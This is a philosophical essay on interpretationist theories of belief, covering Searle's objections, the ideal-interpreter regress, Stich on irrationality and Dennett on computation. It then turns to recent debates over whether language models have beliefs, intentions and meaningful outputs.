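Searle's form of the first objection starts from his idea that some things exist only relative to observers. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture published in 1990, he argued that something is a sentence only relative to an agent who uses it as one. He thinks as-if beliefs are similar, because a thermostat has them only in the sense that somebody talks as if it did. But the person who talks this way must have a mind, and her thoughts can't all be as-if thoughts, or we would need somebody else to ascribe them to her. Searle concludes that some thoughts must be intrinsic.

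This is a good argument against the view that a creature has beliefs only once somebody has interpreted it, because there could never have been a first believer if nobody existed to interpret it. Dennett didn't hold this view, because he thought the pattern in behaviour exists whether or not anyone notices it. Davidson came closer to it. In a 1992 article he argued that a creature's responses can't by themselves settle whether it is thinking about a table or about events on its own skin. He thought a second creature had to respond both to the table and to the first creature. The two could presumably become thinkers together, which would avoid an infinite series. But the view seems to imply that if nobody ever overheard a man say "chair", there would be no answer to what he meant.

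The philosopher Robert Williams makes a similar complaint about Dennett in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes him as saying that if each person's beliefs depended on other people's projects and beliefs, the result would be "a morass of circularities". Williams therefore took Dennett to be describing how we attribute beliefs rather than what beliefs are. This charitable reading is hard to reconcile with Dennett's claim that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer.

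### The ideal interpreter

A common reply is that belief depends on what an interpreter would say, and that no interpreter has to exist. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, states the view in roughly this way:

> x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with enough information about x would, if she existed, judge that x believes that p.

The ideal interpreter is a human being with perfect concentration who never misapplies our usual methods. She may know anything about x's movements and surroundings, but she can't start out knowing what x believes, since the theory would then be empty. Appealing to her solves the problem of the first believer, which had beliefs because an ideal interpreter would have found them if there had been one.

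But the ideal interpreter's judgements are themselves beliefs. On this theory, they are beliefs because a second ideal interpreter would attribute them to the first, and the second interpreter's judgements would require a third. Appealing to an ideal interpreter therefore hides the regress by moving it from actual people to imaginary ones.

Byrne accepts that the formula takes the interpreter's beliefs for granted, and concludes that it can't tell us what having a belief consists in. He compares it to the claim that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it to be good. That might be true and worth knowing, although the word "good" appears on both sides. An interpretationist who only wanted to say that our best judgements about belief always match the facts could accept Byrne's conclusion, but Dennett can't, because he claims that interpretability is all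 there is to belief.

Byrne also doubts that the judgements always match the facts. He imagines an extraordinarily perceptive man who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is interpreting him. The man would notice any interpreter, however discreet, and change his mind, so no interpreter could ever discover this belief.

A more ordinary case is a man who glimpses a rabbit in long grass while out walking alone. He has seen plenty of rabbits, so he shows no reaction, and he has forgotten it by the time he gets home. He believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who watched his every movement would have no reason to attribute that belief to him. Looking at his retina or brain needn't help her, because our usual methods don't tell us which brain states go with which beliefs.

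The difference lies in what the man would have done. If he had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, he would have mentioned the rabbit. An interpreter who knew this could get the right answer, but she would need to know a vast number of such facts about things that never happened, and nobody who interprets people by watching them knows that many. Byrne takes this to refute Dennett and Davidson, as he reads them. He adds that none of his objections counts against the view that beliefs depend on dispositions to behave.

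### Taking the interpreter out

The American philosopher David Lewis showed how interpretationism could work without an actual interpreter. He imagined a man called Karl and asked how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, wants and means, rather than how anyone could find out. Some possible ways of assigning beliefs and desires to Karl make what he does, and what he would do in other circumstances, more reasonable than others do. On this approach, Karl has whatever beliefs the best assignment attributes to him.

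Nobody has to compare the assignments, just as nobody has to write out the shortest description of Dennett's bar codes for it to be the shortest. So there is no interpreter whose beliefs we would have to explain next. The man on his walk believes there is a rabbit ahead because an assignment that includes this belief fits what he would have told the hunter. The man who would notice any interpreter is no longer a problem either, since the theory doesn't mention interpreters.

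Some circularity may remain in the standards for a good assignment. If an assignment has to make Karl reasonable, whose idea of what is reasonable should it use? *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could speak, perhaps because lions care about different things. The correct interpretation of a lion should surely reflect the lion's interests, not the interpreter's.

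The same article describes a reply by the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, who thinks we can say which pattern of behaviour matters only by pointing to the creatures that notice it, namely the human interpreters whom developmental psychologists study. Their interpreting is also behaviour that has such a pattern, which other interpreters could notice. Similarly, we might define a range of sounds as those that dogs can hear. Dogs make sounds in that range themselves, and the sounds would exist even if there were no dogs.

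I think this stops the regress, because no belief depends on another belief to make it real. It won't satisfy a critic who demands a definition of belief in terms of physics, but Searle can't object on that ground, since he also thinks we have to define a belief by its content.

### Searle on computation

The second difficulty concerns causation. A woman takes her umbrella because she believes it is raining. But if her belief is a pattern in what she does and would do, taking the umbrella is part of the pattern, and it is odd to say that a pattern causes its own parts. Searle thought that as-if states explain nothing. For example, water behaves as if it wants to reach the bottom of a hill, but it doesn't flow downhill because of any such desire.

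His most detailed argument of this kind is about computer programs. The Chinese Room was meant to show that symbols don't get their meaning from a program. In 1990 Searle added that nothing in physics makes anything a symbol in the first place:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
2. A physical state is a 0 or a 1 only because somebody treats it as one.
3. So a machine computes only relative to somebody who treats its states in this way.
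4. Being treated in this way gives the machine no causal powers beyond those of its physical parts.
5. So we can't explain how the brain causes thought by saying that it runs a program.

Engineers might use 4 volts for one symbol and 7 volts for the other, but they could also build a computer from water pipes or, as Block suggested, cats, mice and cheese. Searle went further and claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He admitted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought the second step would still be true.

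We seem to explain things by mentioning programs. For example, we might say that a key has a certain effect because the machine is running one text editor and not another. Searle thought such explanations work by referring indirectly to the programmer, much as we might explain what happens in a novel by saying that Tolstoy wrote it. The brain has no programmer, so we can't explain what it does in this way. A person who consciously follows the rules of long division is a different case, because her awareness of the rules helps to cause what she writes.

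Cognitive scientists sometimes seem to put a little man, or homunculus, inside the head to read the brain's symbols. Dennett proposed replacing him with a team of stupider homunculi. For example, a machine can multiply six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, and it can do those additions through operations on binary digits that are simple enough for a switch. Searle replied that somebody still has to treat the positions of the switch as 0 and 1.

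### Objections to the argument

Searle made the same case in a letter to The New York Review of Books in 1990, and the biologist John Maynard Smith replied that something isn't a computer just because it can be described in computational terms. We can use a computer to simulate digestion or an aeroplane landing, but we can't use a stomach to simulate an aeroplane.

Endicott similarly argues that we should look at how the wall's parts are disposed to affect each other over time, not just at their state during one short period. If someone running WordStar had pressed a different key, a different letter would have appeared. Nothing in the wall would have changed in the corresponding way, so the wall merely happens to match one run of the program. Endicott also observes that Searle's only reason for thinking that computation causes nothing is his claim that it depends on observers.

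Preston's *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* defends part of Searle's position. Preston thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong term, because whether a device is a computer depends on whether somebody, at some time, assigned symbols to its electrical states, not on what anyone now thinks of it. Whether somebody did so is an objective matter, just like whether a central bank issued a banknote. But the choice of symbols was arbitrary, and Preston thinks nothing in physics, chemistry or biology depends on such a choice.

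A simple circuit shows how much this concedes. Its output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high stands for 1, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0, it computes "or", because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. So the name of the operation depends on our labels, as Preston says. But the causal relation between the voltages is a fact about the circuit. When both inputs are high, lowering one will lower the output under either labelling.

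Searle could reply that this relation is just physics. It is, but the description leaves out what the circuit is made of, and many different devices share the relation. An interpretationist can use such relations to explain behaviour without claiming that the labels cause anything.

### Whether patterns explain actions

Bennett asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be more precise. He answers that the chemical explanations of different episodes may have nothing in common. An animal may dig, climb or chase, after seeing, hearing or smelling quite different things, and all these episodes share is that the animal does something likely to get it food. An animal that just waved its tentacles whenever it detected a certain chemical in the water would show no such variety, and we would have no reason to mention what it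 wants.

Bennett thinks we may ascribe beliefs and desires only when they unify behaviour in this way, which excludes thermostats. We can use the same rule to choose which ones to ascribe. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or just want them to climb a tree. The first explanation is better if the monkey also calls when its companions would need to respond to a leopard in some other way. Bennett says that without some theory of when such explanations are legitimate, the intentional stance would be "a kind of dim poetry".

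Something can still unify or predict behaviour without causing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still won't prevent the storm. Changing someone's belief, by contrast, can change what they do. If we convince the woman that the rain has stopped, she will leave her umbrella at home, and she may also hang out the washing and cancel her taxi.

On a purely behavioural version of interpretationism, however, changing her belief is the same thing as changing what she is disposed to do. Saying that she took the umbrella because she believed it was raining is like saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. This can be true and informative, since we learn that a tougher glass would have survived, but we have to examine the glass's structure to find out what made it fragile. An interpretationist who wants beliefs to be causes in a stronger sense must say that something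 inside the woman is responsible for the pattern. The condition on internal processing that excluded Blockhead also meets this need.

Dennett resisted tying beliefs to inner states. Stich quotes his example of a murder in Trafalgar Square, in which Jacques, a Frenchman, shoots Pierre. Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. Dennett says all four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, though their experiences have been so different that they probably share no single inner state. Stich agrees that their inner states probably differ, but thinks they only need to be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

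Stich also points out that Dennett conceded we would have to rethink who has beliefs if some "people" turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled remotely. But the puppets would be just as predictable as before. If the discovery matters, beliefs can't be mere conveniences for prediction, and what produces the behaviour must matter too.

Searle would still object that neurons cause all our behaviour and that calling their activity a belief adds nothing. Maynard Smith raised a similar problem for Searle's own view. When a man pulls his hand out of a flame, processes in his brain cause the movement, so it isn't clear what is left for his conscious pain to cause. In the letter Maynard Smith was answering, Searle had said that consciousness can have effects because it is a higher-level feature of the brain, as solidity is of a table. But if higher-level features can be causes even though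 neurons cause all our behaviour, an interpretationist can say the same about the organisation that underlies a pattern of belief.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

Dennett's predictor begins by assuming that people are rational, and Stich thinks this makes it impossible to describe their mistakes. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. The customer could still treat the boy as rational by supposing that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. But Stich says we would all first assume that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head.

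Allowing for such limits can matter a great deal. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that ended in an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that every competent engineer recognises as a sign of danger, but nobody could have worked this out until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the accident. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it would have known of the danger. Oscar didn't, and a board of inquiry should excuse him.

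Desires raise a similar problem. A man allergic to chocolate may know that one bar will give him a week of painful hives, and still want it and eat it. If people had only the desires they ought to have, we couldn't say that he wanted it.

Dennett had written that when someone's behaviour surprises us, we first ask whether he misheard or wanted something else, and only then question his rationality. That is a poor description of how we treat the boy who gives the wrong change. Dennett answered the example more directly in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), pointing out that if we tell the boy about his mistake, we expect him to be surprised, apologise and hand over the two cents. We expect this because we think he believes he gave the right change and doesn't want to cheat anyone. So most of what we predict about him still depends on treating him as rational.

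This is correct, but it doesn't explain the mistake. Dennett thought that predictions of lapses belong to the design stance, and that the intentional stance can offer only rough generalisations about human weaknesses. Stich objects that psychologists have studied errors of reasoning in detail and describe them in terms of what people believe and infer. Stich says these psychologists' hypotheses would be incoherent if Dennett were right.

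Dennett sometimes appealed to evolution instead, suggesting that natural selection favours creatures with mostly true beliefs. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat everything that looks similar as poisonous, even if most of it is safe. He adds that a method of reasoning can be invalid and still usually give the right answer.

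### Interpreting imperfect reasoners

Stich also finds a more flexible view in Dennett's work. Dennett imagined that each system has a set of steps by which it gets from one belief to others. A perfect reasoner's set would contain every valid step, while a real reasoner's contains fewer, though it can't be empty. We could then try to find which set best predicts a particular person. Dennett worried that this would be like adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that we learn a great deal about how people really think, but insisted that this knowledge rests on a framework of ideal rationality.

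The comparison with chess isn't convincing, because we can describe how someone reasons without approving of it. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger gets 26 when she takes 38 from 52, and 36 when she takes 17 from 41, but she gets 58 minus 36 right. An observer who knows her method can predict all three answers, while one who assumes she subtracts correctly will be wrong about the first two. By Dennett's own test for real patterns, the interpretation that includes the child's mistake is better, since it describes her answers more briefly than a correct rule with a long list of exceptions.

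Stich would drop ideal rationality altogether. On his account, to say that someone believes that p is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would normally make us sincerely say "p". The similarity includes the inferences the state leads to. This explains why we accept some excuses and not others. Stich imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto says he saw the light and remembered the rule, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We don't believe him because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves, but we would accept a mistake in arithmetic because most of us have made one.

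Another of Stich's reasons for dropping the ideal is that it is often unclear what someone ought to believe. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there. Logic doesn't answer these questions, and evolutionary theory could answer them only with detailed knowledge of the frog's body and surroundings, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

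A drawback of Stich's own standard is that it makes belief depend on resemblance to whoever is speaking. Someone can learn a foreign chess player's weaknesses without sharing them. Similarly, a creature with unfamiliar senses and habits of inference might be highly predictable once we had learned how it reasoned, yet Stich's account would leave us no comfortable way to say what it believed. That seems to be a limit of our vocabulary rather than of the creature's mind.

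Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that ordinary people also use many different standards when they attribute beliefs, as recent work by philosophers and psychologists shows. He thinks interpretationists must either stop treating such standards as part of what belief is or accept many standards that vary with context. Either way, he says, they should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between interpreters.

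### A revised interpretationism

A version of the theory that takes account of these objections might say:

> S believes that p if and only if (a) the interpretation that best fits what S does and would do, including S's characteristic mistakes, contains the belief that p, and (b) S's internal organisation is responsible for the pattern that this interpretation describes.

This version avoids the regress because it mentions no interpreter, and it answers Stich's objection because the best interpretation of the boy can include his trouble with sums. How much inconsistency a believer can have, a question researchers now also ask about language models, depends on how well any such interpretation fits. This version only partly answers the causal objection. Clause (b) requires something inside S to produce the pattern, but not a separate inner state for each belief, so it may sometimes be impossible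 to say which belief caused a particular action.

Dennett would have disliked clause (b), because it lets discoveries about the brain count against our having beliefs, and he thought our idea of ourselves as responsible agents depended on having beliefs. Searle would object that the clause still doesn't mention consciousness. But a conscious being can be equally bad at arithmetic, so he would need his other arguments to show that the clause should mention it.

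## Philosophical arguments about belief in language models

The Blockhead objection to interpretationism hardly applies to language models. Blockhead is a hypothetical machine that takes its replies from a table with a separate entry for every possible conversation, and no language model has room for such a table. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences of just three tokens, so the model could not store even one bit about each of them. It may reproduce some common passages word for word, but most of its replies must come from something more general than a list. Someone who denies that Blockhead has beliefs because its processing is too simple therefore needs another reason to deny that language models have them.

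Searle's appeal to first-person knowledge is harder to apply to language models. He knew that he meant rabbit and not undetached rabbit part. A chatbot asked about this will probably also answer that it means rabbit. But it learned from the writing of people, who give that answer, so we would expect the same reply whether or not the model meant anything. This also raises the more basic worry that a model's words have only the meaning people have given them.

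### Borrowed meaning and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine bibliotechnism, the view that language models pass on human knowledge as libraries and printing presses do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They base it on an idea of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a model's text has at most derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and it still does in every later printing, even in a copy made by accident when a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier. Derivative meaning is close to Searle's derived intentionality. However, unlike a photocopier, a language model often writes sentences that nobody has written before.

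Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain how new sentences have meaning. They imagine a program that copies single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the whole sentence means no more than sand blown into the shape of letters. A second program takes a real sentence and swaps the names, which might give "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Language models preserve a broader property, which is whether English speakers can understand the text. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish produces gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit both the meanings of its words and the way they fit together.

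New names are harder to explain. The researchers asked GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", born in the 18th century, who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and died in the reaction that followed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In another task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. No earlier text could have referred to these parts, since they didn't exist until the model drew them.

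If such names have only derivative reference, that reference must come from somebody's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider whose intentions these might be. One possibility is the people who rate a model's answers during training, but models without this training also write meaningful text. Another is the developers, who might intend everything the model writes to have a meaning, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything. The user's intentions don't seem necessary either, because the name would still seem to refer if a random process had produced the user's request.

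They consider the remaining source, the reader, the most promising, but they object that readers can find a use for sounds that aren't words. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and the croak sounded like "rain". An English speaker could use it to forecast the weather, but the frog would not be speaking English.

On standard theories of names, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new names language models produce are some evidence that the models have intentions. Interpretationism would explain how models could have intentions without being conscious. Lederman and Mahowald admit that a critic could instead deny that the new names mean anything, and they have some sympathy with this reply.

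The Robespierre example is weaker than it looks. Much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, something must make it so. An interpretationist would ask more questions, such as where Marion Starlight was born, and check whether the answers still fit Robespierre. A bibliotechnist could say that the name refers to whoever best fits the description. The words of the description get their meaning from us, so the model would need no intention of its own. The picture is a better example because its parts are new, but even there a name might just be short for a description such as "the tower on the left".

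Findings about a model's activations could help us choose between these explanations. Suppose researchers found an internal state that was active both when the model wrote about Robespierre under his own name and when it wrote about Marion Starlight. If changing that state changed what the model wrote in both cases, this would suggest that the model was keeping track of one man throughout, which is at least part of intending to refer to him.

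### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also think that meaning depends on intentions, but draw the opposite conclusion. They think models lack suitable intentions, so nothing the models produce means anything, presumably including the name "Marion Starlight".

To show why intentions matter, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the equipment, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said was false. Her word meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. They extend this to all words. Any set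 of sounds or marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect them with one. In Sita's case, it is enough that she has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment and that the first led her to speak, even if she couldn't put this into words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing of this kind. It splits text into tokens that often aren't meaningful units, and it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. Networks of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the calculation indicates that the numbers stand for words. Sita can tell someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University because she remembers things about the subway. They think the model has only learned which tokens tend to occur together. We find its answers meaningful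 because we pretend that a competent speaker produced them, as we might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence. They call this ersatz meaning.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the list of numbers the network starts with. Each layer then changes the list to reflect the preceding tokens, so "bat" gets different activations after a discussion of cricket than after a discussion of caves. Researchers can investigate whether these differences function as Sita's two concepts do.

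The more general claim, that one could interpret the numbers in endlessly many ways, doesn't depend on such details. But one could also interpret the firing of neurons in many ways. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker's internal representations correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. If this is enough to give a pattern of neurons a definite meaning, similar correspondences should also give the numbers in a language model a definite meaning.

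Interpretationists can also agree that Sita meant the animal, because that interpretation fits the rest of her behaviour. She might call an animal rescue service, and she will say that she was wrong when she sees the object up close. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a chatbot's answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly, and they hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in it. An interpretationist would say that the rest of the sentence already favours the animal and that further questions about fur and wings could likewise confirm this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the answers to those questions need interpreting too, which is Quine's problem again.

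### Thoughts that come from a language

Many people who accept that a model's outputs mean something still deny that the model thinks. Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who believes that models lack original intentionality and that it may therefore make no sense to say they understand anything. *Going Whole Hog* defends the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. When a critic names something that models lack, Cappelen and Dever ask whether people really have it.

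Cappelen and Dever give the example of a woman called Alex, who thinks, "Quarks come in three colors." She couldn't have had this thought before she learned the words, and it is about quarks because the sentence was already about quarks. The content of her thought therefore came from outside her. They say the same about the beliefs she forms by looking around, because natural selection shaped her senses to represent certain things. If having an outside source prevented a state from being a belief, Alex might have no beliefs at all. Perhaps her thoughts are intrinsic because she could decide to use a word in an unusual sense, but a chatbot can also do this if asked.

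Searle anticipated part of this reply and, as Cappelen and Dever acknowledge, said that intrinsic intentionality was compatible with a thought's content depending on things outside the thinker. By "intrinsic" he meant real intentionality, as opposed to as-if intentionality and the derived intentionality of "sentences, pictures, etc." Cappelen and Dever reply that the dispute depends entirely on what the "etc." covers, and that they see no principled reason why it should cover a model's states but not ours.

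They are right that a model's internal states are unlike sentences. People use the words on the screen as they use the words in a book. But hardly anyone looks at the activations that produce those words, and the activations would have the same effects even if nobody ever did. If the activations are about anything, it isn't because people use them as signs. As with the robot that protects its sleeping owner, Searle would have to say that they aren't about anything. Their claim that models "decide what to believe just as much as people do" is much less convincing, because its only support is a challenge to critics to prove otherwise.

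Cappelen and Dever also doubt that looking inside a network could settle the matter by itself. Suppose neuroscientists found that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle. This wouldn't show that you were representing Argentina. We need an account of what makes a state about one thing rather than another before we can interpret such discoveries.

### The charge of over-attribution

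DeVita (2026) argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes mental states to far too many machines. It would let us say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, that IBM's Watson thinks certain genes cause cancer, and that the chatbot Claude wants to answer our questions. It would even let us say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to search a flat for dust, though DeVita says such an explanation "isn't tracking reality". He suggests that people evolved to read the minds of creatures with similar nervous systems, and that chatbots trigger this ability by mistake.

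This is a reason to distrust first impressions, but interpretationists don't rely on them. Lederman and Mahowald require an explanation in terms of beliefs to be accurate, to make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and to make those predictions easy to work out. A belief-based explanation of ELIZA's behavior fails these tests, and the same is probably true for simple vacuum cleaners. An engineer could explain most of what such a vacuum cleaner does by describing how it covers a room and what makes it turn.

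Nobody has a comparably simple description of a language model. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and then ask about her, we can predict that it will say she teaches students and reads French by treating it as believing what we said. We couldn't work this out by hand from billions of weights. If the model wrongly adds that she works at Harvard, we can predict that it will say her office is in Cambridge. If its answers about her constantly contradicted one another, Lederman and Mahowald would no longer interpret it as having these beliefs.

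*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having beliefs, from versions that add further conditions. Some pure versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs. The paper also concludes that all viable interpretationist theories ascribe beliefs and desires to language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. If so, someone who considers these ascriptions absurd can't avoid them by making interpretationism slightly stricter.

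Language models are much less useful to Searle as a counterexample to interpretationism than thermostats were. Nearly everyone agreed with him that thermostats have no beliefs, so he could use that as a premise. People disagree about whether chatbots have beliefs, so a critic who says that interpretationism gives the wrong answer about them has to argue for that claim.

Part of DeVita's reason is that words such as "belief" normally refer to states of living creatures with brains, so using them for computers causes confusion. He proposes neutral counterparts of knowledge, belief and desire, which he calls K-states, B-states and D-states. Suppose a system is asked what colour the sky is. It is in a K-state if it picks out the one true answer from its stored information, a B-state if it gives each of several answers a degree of certainty, and a D-state if it ranks the answers by how well they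 serve a goal.

A telephone directory that can be searched by name seems to qualify for a K-state, so the proposal is almost as permissive as the theory it replaces. It also relies on interpretation. A string of characters is a true answer about the sky only if it means something, and DeVita requires a system to be "interpretable as handling queries and information" in the right way.

### Quasi-belief

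The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to keep the interpretations without deciding whether machines really have minds. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which he ascribes to the thread of a conversation instead of to the underlying model. In outline, the definition is:

> S quasi-believes that p if and only if S's behaviour is interpretable as that of a system that believes that p.

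The test for being interpretable is much like Dennett's. Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs require little, so even a robot vacuum cleaner can have them.

Quasi-belief is similar to Searle's as-if belief, but it doesn't rule out belief. When Searle says that a lawn has as-if thirst, he means that it isn't thirsty, whereas a person who believes that it is raining also quasi-believes it. Dennett would say that a system with rich enough quasi-beliefs has beliefs, and Searle would say that no amount of quasi-belief is enough. Chalmers therefore sets Searle's point aside without conceding it. He grants that it makes sense to ask whether a quasi-belief is a belief, but he doesn't say that any quasi-belief fails to be one.

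Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs can play some of the key roles of beliefs in explaining behaviour even if they aren't beliefs. Dennett would ask what roles are left for real beliefs, and there seem to be none in predicting what a chatbot will write. But whether it really believes anything could still affect how we ought to treat what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if a model asserts nothing, we can't take its word for anything and would have to learn from it in some other way, perhaps as we learn from a thermometer. Its false answers also wouldn't be lies. Similarly, a quasi-intention to refer to Robespierre would explain why a model uses "Marion Starlight" consistently, but wouldn't settle whether the name refers to him.

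In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. He feels that the difference between ELIZA and a language model isn't just one of degree. The definition of a quasi-desire can account for much of this difference, since ELIZA's quasi-desire predicts a few stock questions and little else. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. That is reasonable, but it isn't an objection to using the term in the meantime.

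DeVita calls such explanations hollow because they are psychological in name only. His better criticism is that someone who looks only for counterparts of human beliefs and desires might miss states that only AI systems have.

### Belief in part or on conditions

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks the answer depends on how much has been built around a model. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he is willing to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, one that hasn't been built into a chatbot, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity". A chatbot at least does something, and he thinks talk of belief needs fewer qualifications as developers build models into more sophisticated systems. This resembles Dennett's story of the thermostat that gradually acquired eyes and a fuel budget.

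A system can store knowledge without having that knowledge itself. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, although the dictionary itself seems to know nothing. The paper grants that language models' internal states represent things, but adds that not every representation is a belief, because beliefs have their own standards of correctness. A woman who believes that her train is late is wrong if it turns out to be on time, whereas she could imagine or hope that it is late without making a mistake.

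Anyone trying to find beliefs inside a model would face the same problem. Chalmers, quoted by DeVita, observes that a system with active concepts of killing and of humans might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when researchers know the whole proposition, they may not know whether the system treats it as true, as a goal or as a supposition.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, conclude that language models have internal representations of the world, and reject the argument that a system whose only inputs are text cannot have them. But having beliefs and desires also involves dispositions to act. Someone who wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge. The test for a language model is whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as attempts to reach goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think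 the way models play games suggests that the models form fairly rich plans, but they call the data "not decisive".

Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusion reverses the problem that Blockhead raised. If they are right, a language model may have the right kind of internal states and still lack beliefs because its behaviour isn't stable enough. New evidence could change either part of their assessment, so it is more useful to experimenters than a general claim about what computers can or can't do.

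*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) starts from the observation that users ask chatbots for advice, joke with them and confide in them, and naturally describe them as knowing and wanting things. The paper treats this practice as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to ascribe metaphysically undemanding mental states to models, including knowledge, belief and desire. It urges more caution about consciousness.

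People also say that lawns are thirsty without meaning it literally, so a defender of this view has to show that users mean what they say about chatbots. Cappelen and Dever argue that someone who says that ChatGPT understood a question is neither speaking loosely nor pretending. Even if they are right, sincere speakers can be mistaken. Searle would also reject the claim that having a belief takes little, because he thinks only a being that could be conscious can have beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over what models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and Searle's dispute with interpretationists is a clear example.

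### Whether belief requires consciousness

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that what a creature believes depends on how it behaves and would behave, and on its conscious experiences, rather than on its deeper structure. If behaviour is enough, we may soon have to accept that some language models have beliefs, and perhaps we should already. If consciousness is also necessary, the question is much harder. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that we don't know whether AI systems can be conscious, and that we won't find out before engineers have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness people dispute. Anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness may therefore have to accept that we won't know for a long time whether models have beliefs.

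This would be inconvenient, but it doesn't show that belief is possible without consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* gives an argument that might. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether anything in their heads could produce consciousness. We could hardly know this if having beliefs required consciousness.

Searle could reply that we would naturally assume such aliens were conscious, and that our confidence that they had beliefs would depend on this assumption. If we came to seriously doubt that they were conscious, he would expect us to doubt that they had beliefs too. We would still be certain that they had quasi-beliefs, because we could still negotiate with them and predict what they would do. The example may therefore seem convincing only because we so easily mistake knowledge of their quasi-beliefs for knowledge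 of their beliefs.

Under Searle's Connection Principle, a language model can have beliefs only if it is capable of having conscious states, but it need not be conscious while it writes a particular answer.

### How Searle's view could be defended today

The way developers train language models gives Searle's defenders an argument that he didn't have in 1980. He accepted a robot's humanlike behaviour as evidence of a mind only until we found out how the robot worked. We know that training makes language models reproduce the patterns in text written by people with beliefs, so we should expect their output to be easy to interpret even if the models believe nothing. Schwitzgebel describes the possibility that their resemblance to us is "a shadow play of empty mimicry".

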